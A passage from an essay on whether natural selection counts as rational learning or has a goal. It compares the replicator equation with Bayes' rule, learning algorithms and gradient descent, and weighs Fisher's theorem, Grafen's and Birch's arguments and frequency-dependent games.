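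This standard places no condition on any single decision. The agent needn't treat the digits of π as a coin toss at first, and it could make a million foolish choices before it started choosing well. An observer could never show from a finite record that an agent fails the standard, so the standard is nearly useless for judging an actual animal or program. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit, but they have a general recipe for designing them, whereas bounded-optimal programs are usually hard to design.

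They also don't require agents to choose randomly. In many theories of learning, the goal is to minimise regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent got and the reward the best option would have given. This can require random choices when the environment predicts the agent. In one of their examples, the rewards for both options rise with the probability that the agent chooses the first, and the second option's reward is always at least as high as the first's. An agent that always chooses the first option gets 0.75 but has regret, because the second would have given it 1. If it always chose the second, it would have no regret but would get only 0.25. Minimising regret would therefore mean getting the smaller reward, which seems a poor requirement for rationality.

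The auction partly resembles natural selection. Hypotheses that do well gain wealth, and the allowance lets failed ones be tested again, much as a mutation that has died out can occur again. But on this account, the agent is rational because its estimates are constrained by what it earns. A population of wolves makes no estimates, so neither condition applies to it.

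## Natural selection as learning from evidence

The make-up of a wolf population changes with experience, even though the population makes no estimates. In the simplest models, it changes by the same formula a scientist should use to revise her beliefs. This is probably the best argument that evolution is rational to some degree.

### One formula, two uses

Suppose that 70% of the wolves in a forest are grey, 20% are brown and 10% are black. Cubs have their parents' colour, and the three colours have fitnesses of 1, 1.5 and 2. (Real differences are usually far smaller.) If a type has share $x_i$ and fitness $w_i$, its share in the next generation is

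$$x_i' = \frac{x_i w_i}{\bar{w}}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the mean fitness of the population. Biologists call this rule the replicator equation. Here the mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, so the new shares are about 58% grey, 25% brown and 17% black.

Now take a doctor whose patient has one of three illnesses, which she considers 70%, 20% and 10% likely. She notices a rash, which occurs in 40%, 60% and 80% of cases respectively. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each illness:

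$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

The overall probability of a rash is 0.48, and the new probabilities are 58%, 25% and 17%. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, matches the two rules term by term:

| Natural selection | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| Share of a type now | Probability of a hypothesis before the evidence |
| Fitness of the type | Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (its likelihood) |
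| Mean fitness | Overall probability of the evidence |
| Share in the next generation | Probability of the hypothesis after the evidence |

The match continues over time. After ten generations, 89% of the wolves are black, and ten independent findings as strong as the rash would make the doctor 89% sure of the third illness. In the continuous version of the equation, the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) interprets this difference as the rate at which evidence for a hypothesis accumulates.

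This gives the defender of evolution a new answer to line 2 of the objection. An observer who watches single births and deaths sees accidents, but if she counts the wolves once a generation and treats each type's share of the population as a probability, every change in those probabilities is the one a Bayesian would make.

### Rational but not intelligent

Yudkowsky had already built a definition on this idea in a mailing-list post, *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (2002). He called something a "rational physical process" if we can view it as an imperfect approximation of Bayes' theorem. Such a process encounters a variable and undergoes a lasting change that depends on the variable's value. The change sometimes helps it achieve things later, because the value carries information about what comes next. Evolution qualifies, since the successes of past organisms alter the genes of the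 next generation, and genes that helped before tend to help again. The 20-bit program also seems to qualify, because the score determines which flips it keeps, whereas a program that kept every flip would not qualify.

Yudkowsky reserved "intelligence" for systems that achieve things by using an internal model of some part of reality. Evolution has no such model, so on his definitions it is a rational process but not an intelligent one.

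The definition relies heavily on the word "achieve". A river also undergoes lasting changes that depend on the ground it meets, and the channel it cuts helps later water flow downhill. Yudkowsky requires development towards a goal state that recurs across several classes of physical system, as reproduction does across very different organisms. He thought this excluded the dynamics of stars, but it doesn't obviously exclude the river, since glaciers and mudslides also move downhill.

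Two people in an online discussion agreed about the biology of evolution but disagreed about whether to call evolution rational. One counted any use of evidence that improves behaviour on average as rational, and so considered evolution rational at a very low level. The other said that evolution accumulates evidence without rationality, because rationality involves planning actions with the future in mind. They agreed that they were using the word differently. Requiring planning seems too strict as a general rule, because a child who touches a hot stove and avoids it afterwards has learnt something sensible without planning.

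The person who called evolution slightly rational also said that it changes gene frequencies in the right direction but by much less than the ideal amount. This is correct, although it appears to contradict the exact match with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are 1,000 wolves, and the 700 grey ones leave 700 offspring while the 100 black ones leave 200. Even if litter sizes vary widely by chance, a statistician with these figures would be practically certain that black wolves reproduce faster than grey ones. Yet the share of black wolves rises only from 10% to 17%. That is no larger than the change in the doctor's probabilities after seeing one rash, even though it reflects the outcomes of a thousand lives.

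### Genes as players in a game

Computer scientists have a simple method for someone who must choose repeatedly among several options without knowing which will do well. She chooses each option with some probability, and after each round she raises the probability of options that paid well. If an option has probability $x$ and payoff $q$, and the average payoff is $\bar{q}$, the new probability is

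$$x' = \frac{x\,(1 + \varepsilon q)}{1 + \varepsilon \bar{q}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the speed of learning. This is the multiplicative weights algorithm, a relative of the weighted majority algorithm. As $\varepsilon$ grows without limit, it becomes exactly the replicator equation, as *Making the most of potential* points out.

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, showed that natural selection in a sexual population follows this algorithm when differences in fitness are small. In their model, each gene is a player in a game. Its options are its different versions, called alleles, and the probability of playing an allele is that allele's share in the population. All the genes receive the same payoff, which depends on the fitness of the organism they form together. Because sex keeps breaking up combinations of genes, an allele's spread depends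 on how well it does on average across the combinations in which it appears.

Suppose one gene has alleles A and a, another has B and b, and all four start at 50%. An organism with A and B has a fitness of 1.01, one with A and b has 0.99, and one with a has 1.002 with either B or b. At first, organisms with A have an average fitness of 1.00, so A becomes less common, even though A and B are the best combination. Meanwhile, B becomes more common because organisms with A are fitter with B than with b. After about forty generations, B's share passes 60%, A starts to do better than a, and the best combination eventually takes over. If B had started at 10%, A would have died out before B became common.

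In the long run, a player who uses multiplicative weights with a small $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed to earn nearly as much on average as the best single option would have earned in the same rounds, even if the payoffs vary unpredictably. The guarantee also applies to genes, which is some reason to think natural selection is a good procedure, but it doesn't ensure that a population finds the best combination. The population that lost A missed it even though each gene did nearly as well as it could against the partners it actually met.

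The proof also needs strong assumptions. An earlier version, *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012), assumes an infinite population that mates at random, generations that don't overlap, and no mutation. *Game changing mutation* objects that Chastain and colleagues don't show that the process settles down or that it steadily raises fitness. The 2012 version does cite an older proof that it settles down when selection is weak. In *Diverse forms of selection in evolution and computer science*, Barton, Novak and Paixão remark that one can take the equivalence to explain either why natural selection is so effective or why the algorithm is.

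### What evolution can learn in a reasonable time

Leslie Valiant's model, which requires evolution to succeed in polynomial time, makes the comparison with learning more exact. In *Evolvability* (2009), he considers an organism that has to respond correctly to many combinations of conditions. For example, a cell might need to make a protein only when certain other proteins are present. Let $f(x)$ be the best response to the conditions $x$, either +1 or −1, and let $r(x)$ be the response that the organism's genes produce. If $D(x)$ is how often those conditions occur, the organism's performance is

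$$\text{Perf}(r) = \sum_x f(x)\, r(x)\, D(x)$$

which is 1 if it always responds correctly and −1 if it never does. Each generation tries a limited number of variants of $r$, and each variant has a limited number of experiences. If some variants do clearly better than the current rule, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that does about equally well can take its place. For a class of responses to count as evolvable, this process must succeed for every member of the class and from any starting point.

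Valiant proves that rules such as "respond when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present" are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. For the example rule, a cell that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. If a mutation makes it respond only when protein 4 is present, it is wrong in half of cases. Evolution can therefore reach the rule indirectly, by adding an irrelevant condition that is an improvement at first but must disappear later.

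Rules such as "respond when an odd number of the proteins in a certain set are present" are not evolvable. A rule based on the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even if the set is wrong by only one protein, so selection can't favour sets that are closer to the right one. With 40 proteins, more than a trillion sets are possible. But a learner who can examine individual cases needs only slightly more than 40 cases on average, because each case gives her an equation and she can solve the equations together.

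Everything that is evolvable in this sense is also learnable in the standard sense, but some learnable things are not evolvable. An ordinary learner can examine the individual cases she got wrong, whereas selection depends only on a total score. Valiant's theorems therefore support the claim that evolution is a learner, but they also prove that it can learn less than a learner who can examine cases one by one. The theorems concern what is possible in principle. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who simulated Valiant's model on six kinds of rule, describe it as largely untested empirically.

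Evolution can learn more in other versions of the model. In *Distribution Free Evolvability of Polynomial Functions over all Convex Loss Functions* (2012), Paul Valiant proves that responses given by polynomials of a fixed degree are evolvable under a wide range of conditions. His construction stores the results of earlier tests in the genome, and the mutation mechanism uses them to choose the next test. Each generation's survivors supply one yes-or-no answer. Most of the sophistication is in the mutation mechanism, and nothing known in DNA resembles it. He admits that this is unnatural, and he also analyses a simpler method in which a parent has many offspring that differ from it slightly in random directions and the best one survives.

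### Blind steps and gradients

With enough offspring, the best one will lie close to the direction in which performance improves fastest. This makes the simpler method resemble stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent picks a batch of examples at random, but it calculates rather than guesses which small change to the network's numbers would improve its score fastest, and then makes that change.

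Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove that the steps taken by a class of evolutionary algorithms converge on average to those of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They assume that each step is very small, the score varies smoothly, the slope isn't zero, and the number of variants tried at each step grows towards infinity. The class excludes algorithms that combine the results of several trials, including those that imitate sexual reproduction.

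The condition on the number of variants is very hard to meet. If a network had only two numbers to adjust, a random direction would lie within 45 degrees of the best one a quarter of the time. With 100 numbers, this would happen about once in 14 million billion tries.

Evolution can still climb without finding the best direction, because on a smooth slope half of all sufficiently small random steps go up. When there are 100 numbers to adjust, an average upward step gains about 8% of what a step of the same length in the best direction would gain. Evolution and gradient descent therefore both climb, but at very different speeds, and a population can also split up and climb several hills at once. The comparison would support the case for evolution's rationality more if everyone agreed that gradient descent was rational. Gradient descent calculates a slope, but it has no more of a plan than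 evolution does.

### A law that nothing can break

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank brings all these processes under one formula. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), he writes the change in a set of average trait values, or in a network's numbers, as

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

Here $f$ is a force, usually the slope of performance, and $M$ rescales it. In natural selection, $M$ measures how much the traits vary in the population, because selection can't shift a trait that doesn't vary. $b$ covers changes from other sources, such as the momentum that some training methods add, and $\xi$ is noise. Natural selection, Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent are special cases of this equation.

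Frank derives the formula from the Price equation, which divides a change in an average into a part due to unequal reproduction and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. When the trait is fitness, the part due to unequal reproduction is the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. For the wolves this is 0.11 / 1.2, or about 0.09, which matches the rise in their mean fitness from 1.2 to about 1.29. Frank also shows that no other equally large change in the shares, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, would have raised mean fitness more.

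Frank's law is a way of dividing up change, and he says himself that it is not an empirical hypothesis. It defines a type's fitness by what happened to that type's share. If a flood drowned most of the black wolves, black wolves would have had low fitness in this sense, and the law would still hold. Because it holds for every possible change, we can't use it to tell which changes were sensible responses to evidence.

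Frank writes that natural selection "implicitly" runs an inductive process. He had been more sceptical in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), where he said that the Bayesian analogy, as developed so far, provided "little more than a match of labels". In the later article he finds a good deal of shared mathematics behind the labels, but he doesn't explain who or what does the inferring.

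### Where the match with Bayes' rule fails

Fitness can be greater than 1, but a likelihood can't, because it is a probability. This is easy to fix, because only the ratios between types' fitnesses affect their shares of the population. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) writes fitness as a likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends only on the environment, and the factor cancels out when we compare types.

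A harder problem is that the likelihoods of the possible observations under a hypothesis must add up to 1. If one hypothesis makes a rash more probable than its rival does, it must make the absence of a rash less probable. Fitness has no such limit, and black wolves may do better than grey ones in every kind of winter. We could restore the match between fitness and likelihood by imagining another kind of winter that never comes, in which grey wolves would do better, but then the likelihoods would no longer describe anything about wolves.

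Fitness may also depend on how common each type is, while the chance of a rash doesn't depend on what the doctor believes. Harper therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation.

Mutation is harder to fit into the comparison with Bayesian updating. Under the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, just as no evidence can persuade a Bayesian of something she considers impossible. The match therefore covers the sorting of existing variants but not the origin of new ones. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, stresses that the match holds only for pure selection in infinite populations. When mutation is added, each generation consists of a Bayesian update followed by a redistribution of shares among the types.

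The defender can reply that selection and mutation together have the same form as Bayesian reasoning about something that may change between observations, as *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) argues. In a changing world, a sensible person never becomes completely certain, and mutation likewise stops any type from taking over completely. However, she would base her doubts on how the world tends to change, whereas mutations depend largely on errors in copying DNA.

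Iacovacci prefers to compare evolution to a series of experiments. When an asexual parent has a mutant offspring, the two differ only in the mutation, so the parent can serve as the control and the offspring as the treated patient. The difference in their fitness is the effect of the mutation. Point mutations are blind, so the treatment is assigned roughly at random. This seems to describe how new variants get tested better than the Bayesian comparison does, and it makes blindness an advantage, since experimenters randomise treatments on purpose. But evolution has nobody to compare the two and draw a conclusion, as somebody does in a medical trial; the parent and its offspring just leave more or fewer descendants.

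Chance also breaks the match, because the replicator equation gives the wolves' expected shares and a real population will differ from them. If only ten cubs survive to make up the next generation, there is a 16% chance that none is black, even though black wolves are the fittest. Losing the black wolves this way would be like a doctor ruling out an illness after seeing evidence for it.

Finite populations are a less serious problem than they seem, because statisticians use a similar process on purpose. When they have too many hypotheses to track exactly, they often keep a random sample, copy the ones that predict the data well and drop the ones that don't. This method sometimes loses a good hypothesis by chance, but people still regard it as a reasonable approximation to Bayes' rule. If we accept that description of the method, finite populations alone are no reason to reject it for evolution.

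### Updating without beliefs

Suppose you put £70 in an account that pays nothing, £20 in one that pays 50% and £10 in one that pays 100%. After a year you have £70, £30 and £20, so the accounts hold 58%, 25% and 17% of your money. These are the same numbers as the doctor's and the wolves', but nobody would say that the money had learnt which account was best. Cosma Shalizi, who noticed the match independently of Harper, showed in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, which is a safer claim than the reverse. This doesn't mean that everything that follows the equation is reasoning, because, as Iacovacci notes, the equation describes proportional growth in general.

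The defender can answer that the savings balances show which account paid best but don't use that information, whereas a wolf's genes reflect what worked in the past and also help to build a body that suits the forest. This difference is real, and it is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he required a process to achieve things later. It is a reason to call evolution a rational physical process, but not to say that it believes anything.

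The doctor can use her probabilities to choose a treatment, order another test or decide what to tell the patient, and her choice also depends on what she wants. In natural selection, nothing uses the population's shares to make such choices. A breeder who knew the wolves' fitnesses and wanted as many cubs as possible would breed only from the black ones next season, but in the forest most of the next generation is still grey.

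## Whether natural selection has a goal

The breeder wants as many cubs as possible, so we can judge her choices against that goal. If blind search reliably reaches goals, as stated in line 4 of the objection, natural selection should have a goal too. But nothing in the forest corresponds to the route-finding program's objective function.

It may not matter much if natural selection has no explicit goal, since a program can converge on a target that appears nowhere in its code. Suppose a program starts with the number 1 and repeatedly replaces its current number $y$ with the average of $y$ and $2/y$. It gets 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, and it converges on the square root of 2 from any positive starting point. No line of the code refers to square roots or measures an error, but we can work out from the rule which number the program will approach.

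We can ask whether the way natural selection works implies some quantity that it increases. That quantity has to be something we could identify without first watching the whole process, because an observer who can choose any goal can find one even for a rock. The obvious candidate is fitness.

### Climbing a landscape

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a walk over an "adaptive landscape". Each point stands for a possible make-up of a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection takes the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may be only a local optimum.

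For a single gene with two versions, the picture can be exactly right. Bourrat (2020), in *Adaptation, Local Frequency-Dependent and Global Frequency-Independent Selection*, derives a result known as Wright's formula. If $p$ is the share of one version and $\bar{w}$ is mean fitness, the share changes in one generation by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{2\bar{w}} \, \frac{d\bar{w}}{dp}$$

The last term is the slope of the landscape. This version's share rises if a larger share would raise mean fitness and falls if it would lower it, so the population climbs in either case. The gene from the start of the report has fitnesses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, so mean fitness is $1 + 0.2p$ and the slope is 0.2 everywhere. At a share of 1%, the formula gives a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, as before.

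The formula holds only if selection acts solely through survival, mating is random, fitness depends on one gene, and each genotype's fitness stays constant. If these conditions don't hold, mean fitness can fall. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites a two-gene model that Patrick Moran published in 1964, in which mean fitness falls and the population comes to rest far from any fitness peak.

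Mean fitness can fall when fitness depends on how two genes combine. Suppose long-legged wolves need large lungs, while short-legged wolves do better with small ones. Long-and-large wolves have a fitness of 1.1, short-and-small ones 1.0, and mismatched wolves only 0.5. For simplicity, assume each wolf has one copy of each gene and each cub inherits each gene from either parent at random. If 60% of the wolves are long-and-large and the rest are short-and-small, mean fitness is 1.06. Selection favours long legs, and their share rises to 62%. But almost a quarter of the cubs are mismatched, so mean fitness drops to 0.93.

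Sexual reproduction created the mismatched cubs, so a defender of the fitness landscape will blame it, rather than selection, for the fall in mean fitness. But only selection changed the share of each gene. To settle this, we would need a way to divide the change in mean fitness between selection and everything else.

### What Fisher's theorem measures

Ronald Fisher offered such a division in 1930, but hardly anyone noticed for forty years. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so early readers concluded that mean fitness can never fall. Wright thought the theorem supported his landscape. Fisher strongly objected to this reading and constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

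In 1972 George Price worked out what Fisher had probably meant, and Warren Ewens brought this newer reading to the attention of population geneticists in 1989. On this reading, the theorem covers only part of the change. We first give each version of a gene an "average effect", which is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if an animal carried one more copy of it. Then we let selection alter the shares of the genes while holding the average effects at their old values. With separate generations, the resulting change in mean fitness is

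$$\Delta_F \bar{W} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{W}}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$, the additive genetic variance, is the part of the variation in fitness that the average effects account for.

In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the biologist Alan Grafen (2018) gives an example in which 20% of a population has two copies of a gene, 40% has one and 40% has none, with fitnesses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The mean fitness is 1 and the additive variance is 0.0114, so the theorem's formula gives a rise of 0.0114. Mean fitness actually rises by 0.0074 if the animals mate at random, and by 0.0220 if each fertilises itself. Selection changes the gene's frequency by the same amount in both cases, and the mating system accounts for the difference.

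Grafen thinks Fisher's figure is the right measure of natural selection. When no genotype has an advantage, a change in who mates with whom can still alter the average of a trait such as height. He notes that the additive part of the change is zero in that case, as a measure of selection should be. He also leaves out any later change in how much each gene contributes. Selection works without foresight, so he thinks we should measure it by current circumstances.

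Birch disagrees about those later changes because selection, by making a gene more common, often alters the average effects and so causes some of the change that the formula omits. One proposed repair is to read the theorem as describing selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't act in such an environment in the difficult cases, because it changes the mix of genes.

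Even if Grafen is right about what to call the change, the theorem doesn't give selection a lasting goal. It measures progress in each generation by the genes' values in that generation, then uses new values for the next. If the route-finding program's towns moved after every swap, each swap could shorten the route on the current map, and the program could still finish with a longer route than it started with.

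### Downhill by selection alone

Mean fitness can fall even without sexual reproduction. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If these payoffs are numbers of offspring, offspring copy their parent's strategy exactly, and animals are paired at random, then defectors have more offspring on average than cooperators. Defectors therefore spread through a population of mostly cooperators, and mean fitness falls from nearly 3 towards 1.

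Start with 90% cooperators and 10% defectors. A cooperator averages $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ offspring, and a defector averages $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 4.6$. The mean is $0.9 \times 2.7 + 0.1 \times 4.6 = 2.89$. By the replicator rule, the cooperators' share falls to $2.43/2.89$, or 84%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
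| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

Mean fitness ends at 1, the lowest value that any mixture of the two types can have. The model has no mutation, mating or chance events, so selection alone causes this result.

Fisher's theorem still holds, because it covers only the change in mean fitness that comes from the shift towards defectors, with the two fitnesses kept at 2.7 and 4.6. In the first generation, that shift raises the mean by 0.112. But every animal now meets more defectors, which lowers the mean by 0.187, so overall it falls by 0.075.

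Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it and other types are. This is widespread in nature. Forest trees, for example, need tall trunks mainly because their neighbours have them. If they all stayed short, they could make more seeds instead of wood, but a single tall tree would shade the others, and the tall type would spread.

### Whether each animal maximises its own fitness

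No defector in that population could have more offspring by cooperating, because defecting gets it 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. So perhaps selection maximises each animal's fitness rather than the population's average.

Many biologists who study behaviour ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its fitness, and then check whether it does that. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, Grafen concedes that under frequency dependence there may be no fitness landscape for gene frequencies to climb. He thinks the analogy between an animal and a maximising agent can still hold, and he set out to derive it from population genetics.

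His later proofs use two notions. There is "scope for selection" if animals differ in fitness, so that some heritable trait could change as a result. There is "potential for positive selection" if some feasible variant would spread if it appeared. Birch sets out the four links that Grafen proved:

- If every animal does as well as it possibly could, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If they all fall short by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
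- If some do better than others, there is scope, and each gene's share changes according to how closely the gene goes with fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every animal does as well as it possibly could.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, and that every animal faces the same problem. The original version also excluded frequency dependence and social behaviour. A later version allows social behaviour by using inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's own offspring as well as its effects on its relatives' reproduction.

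Birch accepts the proofs but doubts that they show where evolution stops. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria better than people with none, and people with two copies have severe anaemia. In a malarial region the population therefore settles into a stable mixture while there is still scope for selection. If everyone had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best available trait, and there would be neither scope nor potential for selection. But half of the next generation would have two copies or none, so the population would leave the optimum immediately.

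Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" offers a way round the sickle-cell problem. He compares an evolving population to a tram that makes temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final one. A mutation might eventually give everyone resistance to malaria without anaemia, and the tram would move on. At the final stop, each animal does the best it can given what the others do. The population gets there only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur. Grafen can't use this idea for his links, because he assumes that there is no mutation.

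Birch sorts claims that selection maximises fitness into four kinds, and finds a problem with each:

| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| A population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a maximum | Some stable populations are on a slope or in a valley |
| Selection reliably pushes mean fitness up | It can push it down, and Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change |
| A population is stable exactly when every animal has the fittest available traits | Sickle-cell cases, unless the environment and the mutations cooperate for long enough |
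| Selection reliably pushes a population towards that state | One change may undo another, and Grafen's links don't exclude this |

He is careful not to conclude that all four claims are false. His conclusion is that theory alone supports none of them.

### Hawks, doves and finches

Selection can take a population to a stable equilibrium without maximising its mean fitness, and sometimes without favouring any one type. In the hawk-dove game, animals meet in pairs over a resource worth $V$ extra offspring. A hawk takes it from a dove, two doves share it, and two hawks fight over it, leaving the loser with $C$ fewer offspring. If $C$ is greater than $V$, hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles where a fraction $V/C$ are hawks. Grafen uses $V = 2.5$ and $C = 5$, and gives each animal a baseline of five offspring. Half the animals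 end up as hawks, and the average is 5.625 offspring, compared with 6.25 in an all-dove population.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, discusses the Gouldian finches of northern Australia. Some have red heads and high testosterone, and are good at winning nest holes. Others have black heads, fight less and raise larger broods. There are about three black-headed birds to every red-headed one. When such a population is stable, each bird's traits are the best response to what the rest of the population is doing. Okasha argues that this is a reasonable way to understand adaptation when a trait's fitness depends on how common it is.

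It also lets us keep saying that traits are for something. On a popular theory, a trait's function is whatever it did for the organism's ancestors that made selection keep it. Cactus spines are for deterring herbivores, and a red-headed finch's testosterone is for winning nest holes. But even if each trait has a purpose, it doesn't follow that selection has one. Selection keeps both aggressive and peaceful birds in the same wood by favouring whichever type has become too rare.

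Okasha limits his defence to populations that reach a stable equilibrium. Some never do.

### Going round in circles

A defender of line 4 could still say that we have only ruled out the wrong quantities. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of defectors rises in every generation, so perhaps increasing that share is the goal. It would be an odd goal, but we could identify it from the payoffs without watching the process.

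Cyclic competition is a counterexample to this reply. Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and take territory from blue ones. Blue males guard their mates well enough to keep yellow ones away. Yellow males look like females and sneak past the orange ones, who have too much territory to watch. So yellow spreads when orange is common, blue spreads when yellow is common, and orange spreads again when blue is common. Birch uses such rock-paper-scissors games to show that one gene after another can spread without bringing the population any closer to an optimum.

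Suppose selection takes a population from mostly orange to mostly yellow, then to mostly blue, and then back to mostly orange. If selection always increased some quantity that depended only on the population's make-up, each stage would have to score higher than the one before, and the orange population would have to score higher than itself. That is impossible, so evolution in such a population doesn't optimise any quantity of this kind.

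The value of a yellow throat depends on the lizard's neighbours, so it is a little unfair to compare the lizards to the irrational trader who pays to end up where she began. Her options stay the same throughout. Someone who prefers whichever café is emptier could keep changing cafés forever and still be sensible.

A better reply is that the lizards could have a constant goal, to leave more descendants than their rivals, even if their best strategy keeps changing. A program such as AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself, so its best strategy depends on its current opponent. Such training can go round in circles, with each strategy beating the last and losing to the next, but the program's goal is always to win.

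This works for the lizards but less well for natural selection. If each lineage of lizards is a player in a chess match, natural selection is more like the match. The aim of winning belongs to the players, and the match has no aim of its own that is equally satisfied whether White or Black wins.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common such cycles are. Birch points out that Grafen's links would hold whether the cycles were rare or everywhere, so we need empirical evidence to find out how common they are.

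### What defenders can still say

Samir Okasha surveyed these results in his 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the same title, Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness. Biologists who expect to find well-adapted organisms must support that expectation with evidence about actual organisms.

There is plenty of such evidence, and Birch suggests using it to learn about a population's past. If selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, a trait close to the best available suggests that those conditions held while it evolved. We could use the theory to infer, for example, how a population's ancestors mated or how often useful mutations arose, and then test the inference.

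Biologists who model the best available behaviour can also say that they never needed a theorem proving that organisms are perfect. To predict how many eggs a bird should lay, a biologist has to decide what the clutch size should maximise. Fisher's theorem, extended to cover relatives, supports choosing the individual bird's inclusive fitness rather than the good of the species. The biologist can then test the prediction without believing that any real clutch is perfect. This seems a good defence of treating the bird as if it had a goal, and it doesn't require selection to have one.

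The same framework can include frequency dependence. Birch describes a proposal by Andy Gardner and John Welch to count the traits of the rest of the population as part of the environment that every animal shares. Each animal's traits can then be better or worse solutions to a well-defined problem. The drawback is that the problem may change in every generation, as it does for the lizards.

Bourrat tries to restore a steadier direction by looking at many populations together. Some harmless butterflies resemble poisonous ones, which protects them from birds. The more of these mimics there are in one place, the less the disguise helps, because birds there learn that the pattern is often safe to eat. But across many places and species, being able to mimic is an advantage. Bourrat argues that if we average a trait's effect over enough local populations, the local variations largely cancel, so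 the average stays nearly constant and selection on this global scale does raise mean fitness. He adds that whole groups of species share adaptations such as the lens eye, so the global scale is the one that matters for explaining them.

This argument is persuasive for eyes, which help their owners almost regardless of what the neighbours have. It doesn't show that fitness is selection's goal in general, because the averaging works only if the local populations don't all change in the same direction. Suppose a thousand islands each start with 90% cooperators. If defectors spread on all of them at once, mean fitness across the thousand falls from 2.89 to 2.82, as it did on one island. Bourrat also accepts that we generally don't know a trait's global fitness and can't use it to predict what a local population will do.

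### Persistence and plasticity

An older account of goals doesn't require a system to reach a maximum. The philosopher Ernest Nagel and, more recently, Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have explained goal-directed behaviour in terms of persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it gets back on course after a disturbance, and plastic if it reaches the same end from many starting points. A homing pigeon is both, and so is the 20-bit program, which will reach its target from any string and repair the damage if someone flips a few bits along the way.

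Some evolving populations pass this test easily. In Grafen's simulations of the hawk-dove game, populations that start with 10% and 85% hawks both move towards a half-and-half mixture of hawks and doves. A population of cooperators and defectors also passes. As long as it contains a few defectors, it ends up with almost no cooperators, and it returns to that state if we add more. By this standard, its goal is the state with the lowest mean fitness. The lizard population never settles at one mixture, and in the simplest models of rock-paper-scissors a disturbance moves the population to a larger or smaller cycle, where it stays.

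Most peppered moths in England were pale until soot blackened the trees around the industrial cities and dark moths became the majority. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became the majority again. If we take the goal to be matching the bark, the population was disturbed twice and returned to the goal both times, but if we take it to be a particular colour, the goal itself changed twice.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar features, looks like strong evidence of plasticity. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes, although dolphins descend from animals that walked on land. Bourrat mentions snowy owls and polar bears, which are both white and live in snow, unlike tawny owls and brown bears. Biologists have long used such comparisons to argue that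 selection produced a trait.

We should also count the lineages that did not end up with eyes. Fish that colonise dark caves have repeatedly lost theirs, so sight isn't an end that lineages pursue wherever they start, although "whatever works in these conditions" might be. The starting points are also less independent than they seem, because octopuses and vertebrates build their eyes using some of the same genes, inherited from a common ancestor. The resulting eyes differ in detail too. The light-sensitive cells in our eyes sit behind a layer of nerves and point away from the light, while those in an octopus's eyes point towards it.

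Persistence and plasticity may also be too easy to achieve. The objection about the pinball applies here too, since a marble in a bowl always returns to the bottom. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction could vary independently. A boiler can be on or off at any room temperature until a thermostat connects the two, but the marble's position in the bowl determines the force on it.

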